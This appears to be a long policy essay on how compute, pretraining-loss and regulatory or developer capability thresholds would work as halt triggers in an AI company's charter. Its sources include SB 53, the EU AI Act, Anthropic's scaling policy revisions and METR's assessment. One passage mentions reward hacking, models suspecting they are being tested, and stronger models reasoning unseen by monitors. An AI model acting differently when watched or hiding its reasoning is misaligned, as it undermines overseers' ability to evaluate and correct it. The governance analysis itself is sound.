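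If a student model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher, a company could trip the limit with a harmless model. For example, a teacher might take 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and a small student built to run on phones might take 10^25. Neither run passes the limit alone, but together they come to 1.05 × 10^26, so the clause would forbid the phone model after allowing the far more capable teacher.

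A company could also exceed the limit by training an earlier model further. It could finish a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, release the model, and later resume pretraining for another 8 × 10^25. Read literally, the sample clause allows this because each run stays below the limit. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably extend earlier pretraining in this way. The clause also depends on what the company "expects" when it starts a run, so a company that honestly planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 could continue past 10^26 if the results were good.

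A drafter can close these two gaps by counting all the operations that went into a model's weights and by forbidding the company to start a run above the limit or continue one past it. Distillation and synthetic data are harder, because a sensible rule would have to specify how much of the teacher model's work the student inherits, and researchers don't know how to measure that. Any counting rule in the charter is also a second fixed definition, alongside the compute figure. Epoch AI notes that regulators could account for better pretraining methods by updating their thresholds periodically, but that this is probably not enough when the training process itself keeps changing.

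### Whether a limit on pretraining loss would age better

A fixed compute figure stops tracking capability mainly because methods improve, so a drafter might look for a fixed measure that accounts for better methods. Pretraining loss is a serious candidate. It is a model's average error when predicting text it has not seen, calculated from the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A better method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so a limit on loss would catch some of the progress that a limit of 10^26 operations misses.

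On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that shared safety standards be based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. The essay gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. This is close to a halt trigger, with a condition for ending the halt as well as for starting it.

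Loss has recently fallen much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, stood at 0.902, so a limit of 0.70 would have looked about nine years away at the old rate. In November 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model stood at 0.732, about two and a half months from the limit at the new rate. A company that had written 0.70 into its charter as a distant safeguard would have found it much closer than expected, but the limit would have been working as intended. Over the same period, a limit of 10^26 operations allowed most of the new Claude models.

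However, pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by comparing Anthropic's own loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. As 机器之心 reports, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A charter that forbade a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

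Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that period's progress. So a loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods but misses gains from reinforcement learning. A compute limit at least counts reinforcement learning in part, if the charter includes later stages of training.

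Loss is also easier to manipulate. Kaplan argues that a developer could make it look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers pay for the finished model and never see its pretraining loss. To make a capability score look worse, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues are less sure about subtler cases, such as a company that switches to a different training objective for a good technical reason.

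A charter clause would also have to fix how loss is measured and on what text, as well as the limit itself. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so Davidmanheim warns that loss per token makes Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would help. The clause would still need a fixed set of test text that stays out of every model's training data for as long as the charter lasts, and someone to keep it. If the text leaked, models would predict it well because they had seen it, which could trigger a false halt.

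Larsen and colleagues still think that a loss limit would do good, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect people to notice serious gaming and improve the standard in response. That works for an industry agreement that its members can revise, but it would be hard to do in a charter because each improvement would need a stockholder vote. They also worry that a company could stop training larger models but keep looking for better methods, then use them all at once if it later repeals the limit. The fixed-number clause has the same weakness because it limits training runs but not research.

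Kaplan's more unusual objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Developers would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the measured rate of bad behavior fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Stronger base models can also do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. But the objection still applies to a charter's compute limit if it counts only pretraining.

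### A figure meant to prompt scrutiny

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that much of this criticism misunderstands what the thresholds are for. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an "initial filter" for choosing which models regulators should examine, not as a measure of danger. Tests of the model itself would then determine what the developer must do. Precautions can start when a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests find nothing. Epoch AI similarly thinks compute may still be useful for choosing which models to scrutinize, because the most capable ones will probably still come from the developers that spend the most.

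The reply is a good defence of the thresholds in AI laws, most of which trigger duties such as reporting and testing, but a poor defence of the fixed-number clause, which triggers a ban directly. Heim and Koessler advise pairing crude measures with requirements that are provisional and impose little burden, and a halt that lasts until stockholders vote is neither. The reply also deals better with false halts than with missed ones. Because only models that cross the threshold are tested, testing can clear a harmless model but can't catch a dangerous one that stays below the threshold.

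A filter has to be low enough to catch nearly every model of concern, and each improvement in methods is a reason to lower it further. But if crossing the figure triggers a halt, the drafter has reason to set it higher, because Heim and Koessler also advise a higher figure when the consequence is more severe, and stockholders are unlikely to approve a ban that covers ordinary products. If crossing the figure only required the company to have the model tested, the charter could set it at 10^25 or lower, and a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary test. Even so, if methods improve sixfold each year, a filter at 10^25 would be about as out of date after 15 months as one at 10^26 is today.

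## How regulators have updated, neglected or withdrawn their AI definitions

A compute threshold in a law becomes outdated as quickly as one in a charter, but lawmakers can change theirs without asking any company's stockholders. A charter could therefore use an as-amended clause that names a statute, such as one forbidding any training run above "the number of operations stated in SB 53, as amended". This is also the version of the clause that a Delaware court is most likely to uphold.

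A charter clause that tracks a figure set by lawmakers depends on how well they maintain that figure, and it changes whenever they revise the figure for their own reasons. There is little record of such revisions, because the earliest of these definitions dates from 2023.

| Definition | Who could change it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in California's SB 1047 | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Never took effect, because the governor vetoed the bill |
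| 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a department | Left alone; first advice due by January 1, 2027 |
| 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Left alone, though under review |
| "Safety component" in the EU's AI Act | The EU's legislature | Loosened in July 2026 |
| 10^26 operations in the 2023 US executive order | The Secretary of Commerce | Repealed with the order in January 2025 |
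| Models covered by the 2026 US testing framework | The federal government | Kept from public view |

### California turns a power to update into a duty to advise

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful AI models, would have required a regulator to keep its definition of those models current. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June version would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million until 2027. After that, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute threshold by regulation every year, so that the law covered the models with "the greatest risk of enabling critical harms". Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024.

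A charter tied to this definition would have received a new compute figure each year from officials whose job was to track the danger, which is about as much as a drafter could hope for from a dynamic reference. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, which would have excluded larger and larger runs as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, $100 million will buy about 5.3 × 10^26 in 2029. Even if the division had lowered its own figure to 10^25, the law would have missed every run that cost less than the minimum.

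An earlier version of SB 53, which became law in 2025, would similarly have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions that the bill's supporters made to its opponents that summer. They replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report to the legislature. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

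The report is the job of the state's Department of Technology. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the department to recommend whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must weigh five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to match a federal definition as far as that serves the purposes of SB 53
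- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether people outside the company can check the result

The last three would suit a halt trigger just as well, and they all favor a compute figure. The first is riskier for a charter, because a clause tied to California's definition could end up importing a federal one. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a much higher figure, the department would have to consider recommending it, though the company's stockholders would have agreed only to California's.

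The California Department of Technology accepted comments until June 1, 2026. Its call for input listed the existing definitions and proposed no alternatives, so drafters had no preliminary findings to work from. Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold to 10^25. Even if the department agrees in January 2027, the legislature would have to pass a bill, and most California statutes take effect on the first day of the following year. A new threshold would then probably reach the charter in January 2028, two years after SB 53 came into force. If training methods improve sixfold a year, developers will by then need a thirty-sixth of the compute to get the same result.

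One advantage of following the statute over copying its number is that a company couldn't stay under the limit by splitting one model's training into several runs, which the fixed-number clause allows. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. To get this advantage, the charter has to adopt the whole definition of "frontier model" and not just the figure in it.

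SB 53 offers little to a drafter who would rather use a legal definition of dangerous capability. The law defines "catastrophic risk" by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each large developer then sets its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, in a framework that it writes and must review at least once a year. A halt trigger that adopted "the capability thresholds required by SB 53" would therefore refer to the company's own safety framework. The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which would give a suspicious stockholder some evidence but would not stop the change.

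### Europe's duty to update has produced no update

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk roughly means a risk of harm on the scale of the whole EU market or society. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. Unlike California's department, the European Commission can itself change the figure. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

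The European Commission decides when to change the threshold, and the article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms let a smaller run produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers exceed it, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to pick out a few leading models. The Commission has stated that aim, saying it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

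Most of the known pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and other experts also backed a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

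Little happened in public after that. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from the same note that the criteria for designating individual models as systemic risks had moved down the list. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 9, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In May, a footnote on the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review".

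The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then made 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act but did not change Article 51, which sets the threshold. This fits Bertuzzi's earlier report that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules. In September 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, Article 51 still gave 10^25, so no delegated act (a rule the Commission makes under powers from a statute) had replaced it.

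For those two years, an as-amended clause tied to Article 51 would have worked like a static reference. The company would have accepted the risk of outside control without getting any updates. The delay could also continue after the Commission decides. Under the procedure restated in the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. At sixfold yearly progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than half in six months.

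The clause would also soon have caused a false halt, which is worse for the company, because dozens of models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025. The EU could set its threshold that low because crossing it leads to supervision rather than a halt, and a developer can avoid even the supervision. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the July 2025 guidelines let a developer contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. A charter that copied only the number would leave out this option.

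A drafter could keep it by making the halt depend on the classification itself, so that training stops when a model officially "poses systemic risk". But the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and the number of users is one of the criteria it may consider. A fairly harmless model could then trigger the halt because many people use it, which is a poor reason to stop training even if it is a sensible reason for supervision.

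### How the Omnibus loosened other definitions

The Omnibus kept the AI Act's compute figure but changed other parts of the Act, which shows how a legislature can alter a definition that someone else has borrowed. The Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a regulated product. The EU's legislators thought the original definition of a safety component could make more systems high-risk than they could justify. The new text covers a component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance optimization or quality control no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

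This may well be a better definition for regulating machines and lifts. But if a company's charter had referred to it, the narrower version would have applied to the company from July 27, 2026, without any decision by its board or stockholders, for reasons related to compliance costs across European industry.

The Omnibus also postponed the classification rules and duties for one large group of high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education. Six days before they were due to start on August 2, 2026, it moved the date to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. If a charter referred to systems that are high-risk "under the law in force", its trigger would have stayed inactive for another 16 months. A drafter can avoid this by adopting the definition whether or not the law yet applies it.

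In a third change, the Omnibus withdrew the Commission's power under the Act to approve codes of practice for general-purpose AI by implementing act, on the ground that the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the codes are adequate. If a charter required a code "approved by implementing act", that condition could no longer be met.

### A federal definition that disappeared and one that nobody can read

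President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the first US rule to use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the federal government about any training run above it, or above 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Both thresholds were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

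Charter drafters in 2023 could reasonably have chosen this definition, since it had federal authority and a cabinet department had orders to keep it up to date. But the words "as amended from time to time" don't settle what happens after a repeal. The company could argue that its stockholders had agreed to follow the government's judgment, and that the government no longer considered any model large enough to report. A stockholder could answer that a repeal is not an amendment, so the last version should stay in force. The stockholder's reading fits the purpose of a halt trigger better, since Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office without finding that large models had become safe. A court could still accept the company's reading, because otherwise the charter would keep applying a rule that the government had withdrawn.

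Executive orders are especially vulnerable to sudden withdrawal because a president can revoke a predecessor's order within a day. Repealing a statute requires a legislative vote, so a charter that follows a statute is better protected, but only against sudden changes.

Outsiders can't see the terms of the current federal framework. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If a charter required a halt for any model that "meets the criteria of the federal testing framework, as amended", a stockholder could not find out what the criteria were or whether they had changed.

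The company might know more than its stockholders, because its staff would deal with the officials who run the tests. That makes the problem worse, since only the people with a reason to avoid the halt could tell when it was due. Such a clause would be hard to defend in Delaware, given the weight the N-able decision put on public notice. Access shortly before release also comes too late for a trigger meant to stop training.

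Two more state laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so they have no record of updates while in force. One of them, New York's RAISE Act, has already changed. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their largest models. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the main test is now annual revenue above $500 million. A charter that had followed these changes would now have a test much less suited to a halt trigger, because a young company can train a very capable model before it has any revenue. The other law, Illinois's SB 315, is broadly similar to California's and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

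### Why a regulator may raise a threshold that a halt duty should not follow

Regulators use thresholds to decide which developers deserve their attention, and raising the figure can be right for that purpose. An office with enough staff to examine 15 models a year would probably do the job badly if it had to examine the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Raising the figure lets it concentrate on the few models whose abilities nobody has seen before, and spares smaller companies paperwork on models that are by then routine. Both California's law and the Commission's statement reflect this purpose. The definition in SB 53 is meant to fit models "at the frontier", which moves whenever a leading developer advances.

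A halt trigger, by contrast, is usually meant to stop the company before its model can do a particular kind of harm. Whether the model can do that harm depends on its own abilities, which don't shrink when a competitor trains a better one. Suppose a charter follows a regulator's threshold of 10^25 operations, and after two years the regulator raises it to 10^26 because too many models have crossed it. If methods have meanwhile improved sixfold a year, a run just below the new threshold would match one of 3.6 × 10^27 operations with the old methods. The tenfold increase would therefore allow as much capability as a 360-fold increase would have allowed with the old methods.

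There is a fair case for letting the halt threshold rise a little. Once dozens of developers have models that can carry out a certain attack, one company prevents much less harm by stopping training than it would have when it was the only one. Defenders may also have fixed the weaknesses that made the ability dangerous. But a regulator's new figure doesn't show whether either has happened. An as-amended clause would change the charter in the same way whether officials raised the figure because defences had improved, because they had too few staff, or because France and Germany wanted relief for their own companies.

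Lowering a threshold also causes trouble. Anthropic's proposed cut to 10^25 would subject more models to publication and reporting duties, which a large company can meet at modest cost. But if a company's charter adopts the threshold through an as-amended clause, the same cut would bar that company from training runs that many developers now regard as ordinary, even if legislators were thinking only about reports.

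Tying the charter to the statute would give the company a new reason to try to influence the law. An AI developer that now supports a lower reporting threshold, as Anthropic does, would have to oppose it or see its own training stop. To avoid an imminent halt, the company could also lobby for a higher threshold, which takes no stockholder vote and which its competitors might support. Management has much less influence over a legislature than over its own safety framework, but such lobbying can succeed. SB 53's supporters narrowed the bill in several places to satisfy its opponents.

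## How developers and evaluators have revised their capability levels and measures

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so a charter clause that refers to the policy as amended could change without advance notice to stockholders. It is doubtful that Delaware law would let Anthropic's own charter follow the policy this way, but the nine versions show fairly well what such a clause would have done.

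### How the threshold for AI-driven research changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching it would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it no longer thought that abilities at that level needed the stricter safeguards. The same version added the policy's first AI research threshold, for systems that can significantly advance AI development.

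In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version does not include the entry-level test.

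The test in Version 3.0 was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which models improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement. Suppose a developer's compute and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so the developer would need an 81-fold gain in one year to meet the test.

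The two readings differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall rate of progress. AI mainly improves methods and does little to increase the supply of chips, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor, and in a simple model that gives them equal weight, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the estimate to about ten times. A company whose charter had adopted version 3.0 could therefore have faced a lawsuit over whether its threshold was a twofold or a tenfold speedup of its researchers.

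Anthropic described the version 3.1 changes on its website as minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the test again by also requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If AI tools double the pace of research while other sources of progress run out, the overall pace might stay flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a flat trend gives little reason to expect that.

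| Version | Test for AI-driven research | Duty to pause training | Effect on the chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Model can significantly advance AI development | Kept | Higher for AI research, lower for self-replication |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels, the lower one at entry-level research | Kept | Roughly unchanged |
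| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Dropped, except in two situations that depend on competitors | Much lower |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, measured by capabilities and not productivity | Company says it remains free to pause | Lower |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same, and the trend must point to more acceleration | Same | Lower |

If Anthropic's charter had contained the dated-version clause, with AI R&D-4 in place of the cybersecurity threshold and a date of March 31, 2025, a stockholder could have used the company's own doubts about Opus 4.6 to argue by early 2026 that training had to stop. The argument would have become stronger with each new model. Under the as-amended clause, the entry-level test would have disappeared on February 24, 2026, just as the company was finding it hard to say that its models fell short of it.

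The frozen clause would not necessarily have worked better, because a halt in early 2026 would probably have been a false halt. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 inadequate but still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research was very low. The as-amended clause would have avoided the halt, but only because management removed the test, so it would also have failed to trigger a halt if the danger had been real.

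### How the duty to pause went away

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to containing a halt trigger. As quoted by PC Gamer, it said the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

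A duty to pause can also weaken when a developer changes the safeguards it requires. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for the next level of models, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may well be right, but the company had promised to pause if it could not meet the standard, so easing the standard made a pause less likely even though no capability threshold changed.

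Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

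Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Outside these situations, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

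In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it judges reasonable itself, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly just before a release. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but many readers had taken the promise to pause as unconditional.

An as-amended clause is safer if it takes only the definition of a threshold from the external standard. If a charter had referred to any threshold at which Anthropic's policy calls for a halt, almost no threshold would have met that description after version 3.0. The sample clauses would still have worked because they put the duty to stop in the charter itself, but they would now depend on a threshold that Anthropic's policy uses mostly to decide on reports and safeguards.

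### Levels that OpenAI and Google DeepMind added or dropped

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. In April 2025 the company kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would address that risk through its usage rules and its guidelines for model behavior. Removing the lower levels made little difference to halt triggers, since a drafter was unlikely to choose "medium" as one. But under an as-amended clause, persuasion could no longer trigger a halt. A dated clause would have kept the persuasion threshold, but the company would have had to find someone who could still apply it, as with B Lab's old score.

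Five months later, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. A charter clause that referred to every critical level in the framework as amended would have become stricter, while a clause tied to an earlier version would not have covered manipulation. Two leading developers thus made nearly opposite decisions about a similar risk in the same year, and a charter that followed one of them would have adopted that developer's view of the science.

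### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is the best test so far of how these clauses would work, because the company gave two different answers in one week about whether the threshold had been met.

On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its published report on the model's tests, rated the risk from automated research as low and the model's contribution to faster progress as in line with current trends. Zinner compares later versions of the company's prospectus. In the October 26 filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for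 Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations and overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Zinner thinks both documents can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees with the finding on Mythos 5.2 because METR had estimated a few days earlier that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Cotra, who works at METR, had already concluded on November 6 that the company had crossed the threshold, but was writing personally and had seen only the public evidence.

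The policy's threshold mixes facts about models, facts about the company, and forecasts. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The other way is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress. An observed doubling is a fact about the company's record over many models, while an expected one is a forecast. A halt clause built on this threshold would have given a different result depending on which of these three tests it used.

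| What the clause asks | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has this model met the threshold? | No halt, on Anthropic's own uncertain assessment of Mythos 5.2 |
| Has the company's progress already doubled in speed? | Disputed |
| Does the company expect its progress to double in speed? | Halt from November 10 at the latest |

The sample clauses require the company to stop training "any model that reaches" a threshold. That wording suits a cyberattack ability, which one model either has or lacks. If the clauses used the AI research threshold instead, neither the dated-version clause nor the as-amended clause would clearly have stopped any training on November 10, because the company had identified no model that had reached that threshold. A stockholder could argue that the clause must have been meant to have some effect, and that the natural reading is to stop all training of frontier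 models. A judge might accept that argument, but the drafter would have done better to state the requirement in the clause.

Whether the reference was static or dynamic would have mattered less than this wording. Anthropic did not change the threshold between July 8 and November 10, so a clause fixed to any date in that period would have used the same definition as one that followed amendments.

A company that waits for an observed doubling would stop late, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. A forecast clause avoids this delay, but it lets the company's managers decide when they have formed an expectation. Since an expected doubling is enough, it is hard to say what changed between November 2, when the company "may imminently" have met the threshold, and November 10, when it had. Under a halt clause, eight days of that ambiguity could be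 enough to finish a training run. The prospectus also doesn't specify which future models the company means or how much faster it expects progress to be, so a court would struggle to decide which training had to stop.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR examined the same question from inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, hiring and AI use. It did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

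Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

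That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate falls to 1.1 or rises to 2.9 if METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. This might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

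The measured speedup also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which makes the later speedup look larger. To guard against this, the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A charter that said only "double the previous rate of progress" would leave the company and its stockholders to argue over which years count.

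Under the determination clause, METR's report might not have counted as a determination. An estimate of 1.9 that could easily be 1.5 or 2.8 makes it plausible that progress has doubled, but does not establish it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the weaker standard, plausibility, for its finding about mid-July. A charter therefore has to state how sure the Evaluator must be. If the Evaluator must find a doubling more likely than not, halts will come later and fewer will be mistaken than if a plausible case is enough.

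Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The material METR could not publish included forecasts of future models' performance, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its determination five days later.

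Anthropic defends the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The defense is reasonable for a company worried about a race, and it would apply equally to a halt trigger. If a charter depended on this kind of evidence, stockholders would therefore have to trust the Evaluator. A stockholder who sued could probably get some of the evidence through the court, under a confidentiality order, but would first need enough public information to bring a credible claim.

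The redactions also limited what the public could learn from Anthropic's August report. The public text put the speedup below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put it just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A stockholder who read only the public text would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff did.

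### When the measure changes and the model doesn't

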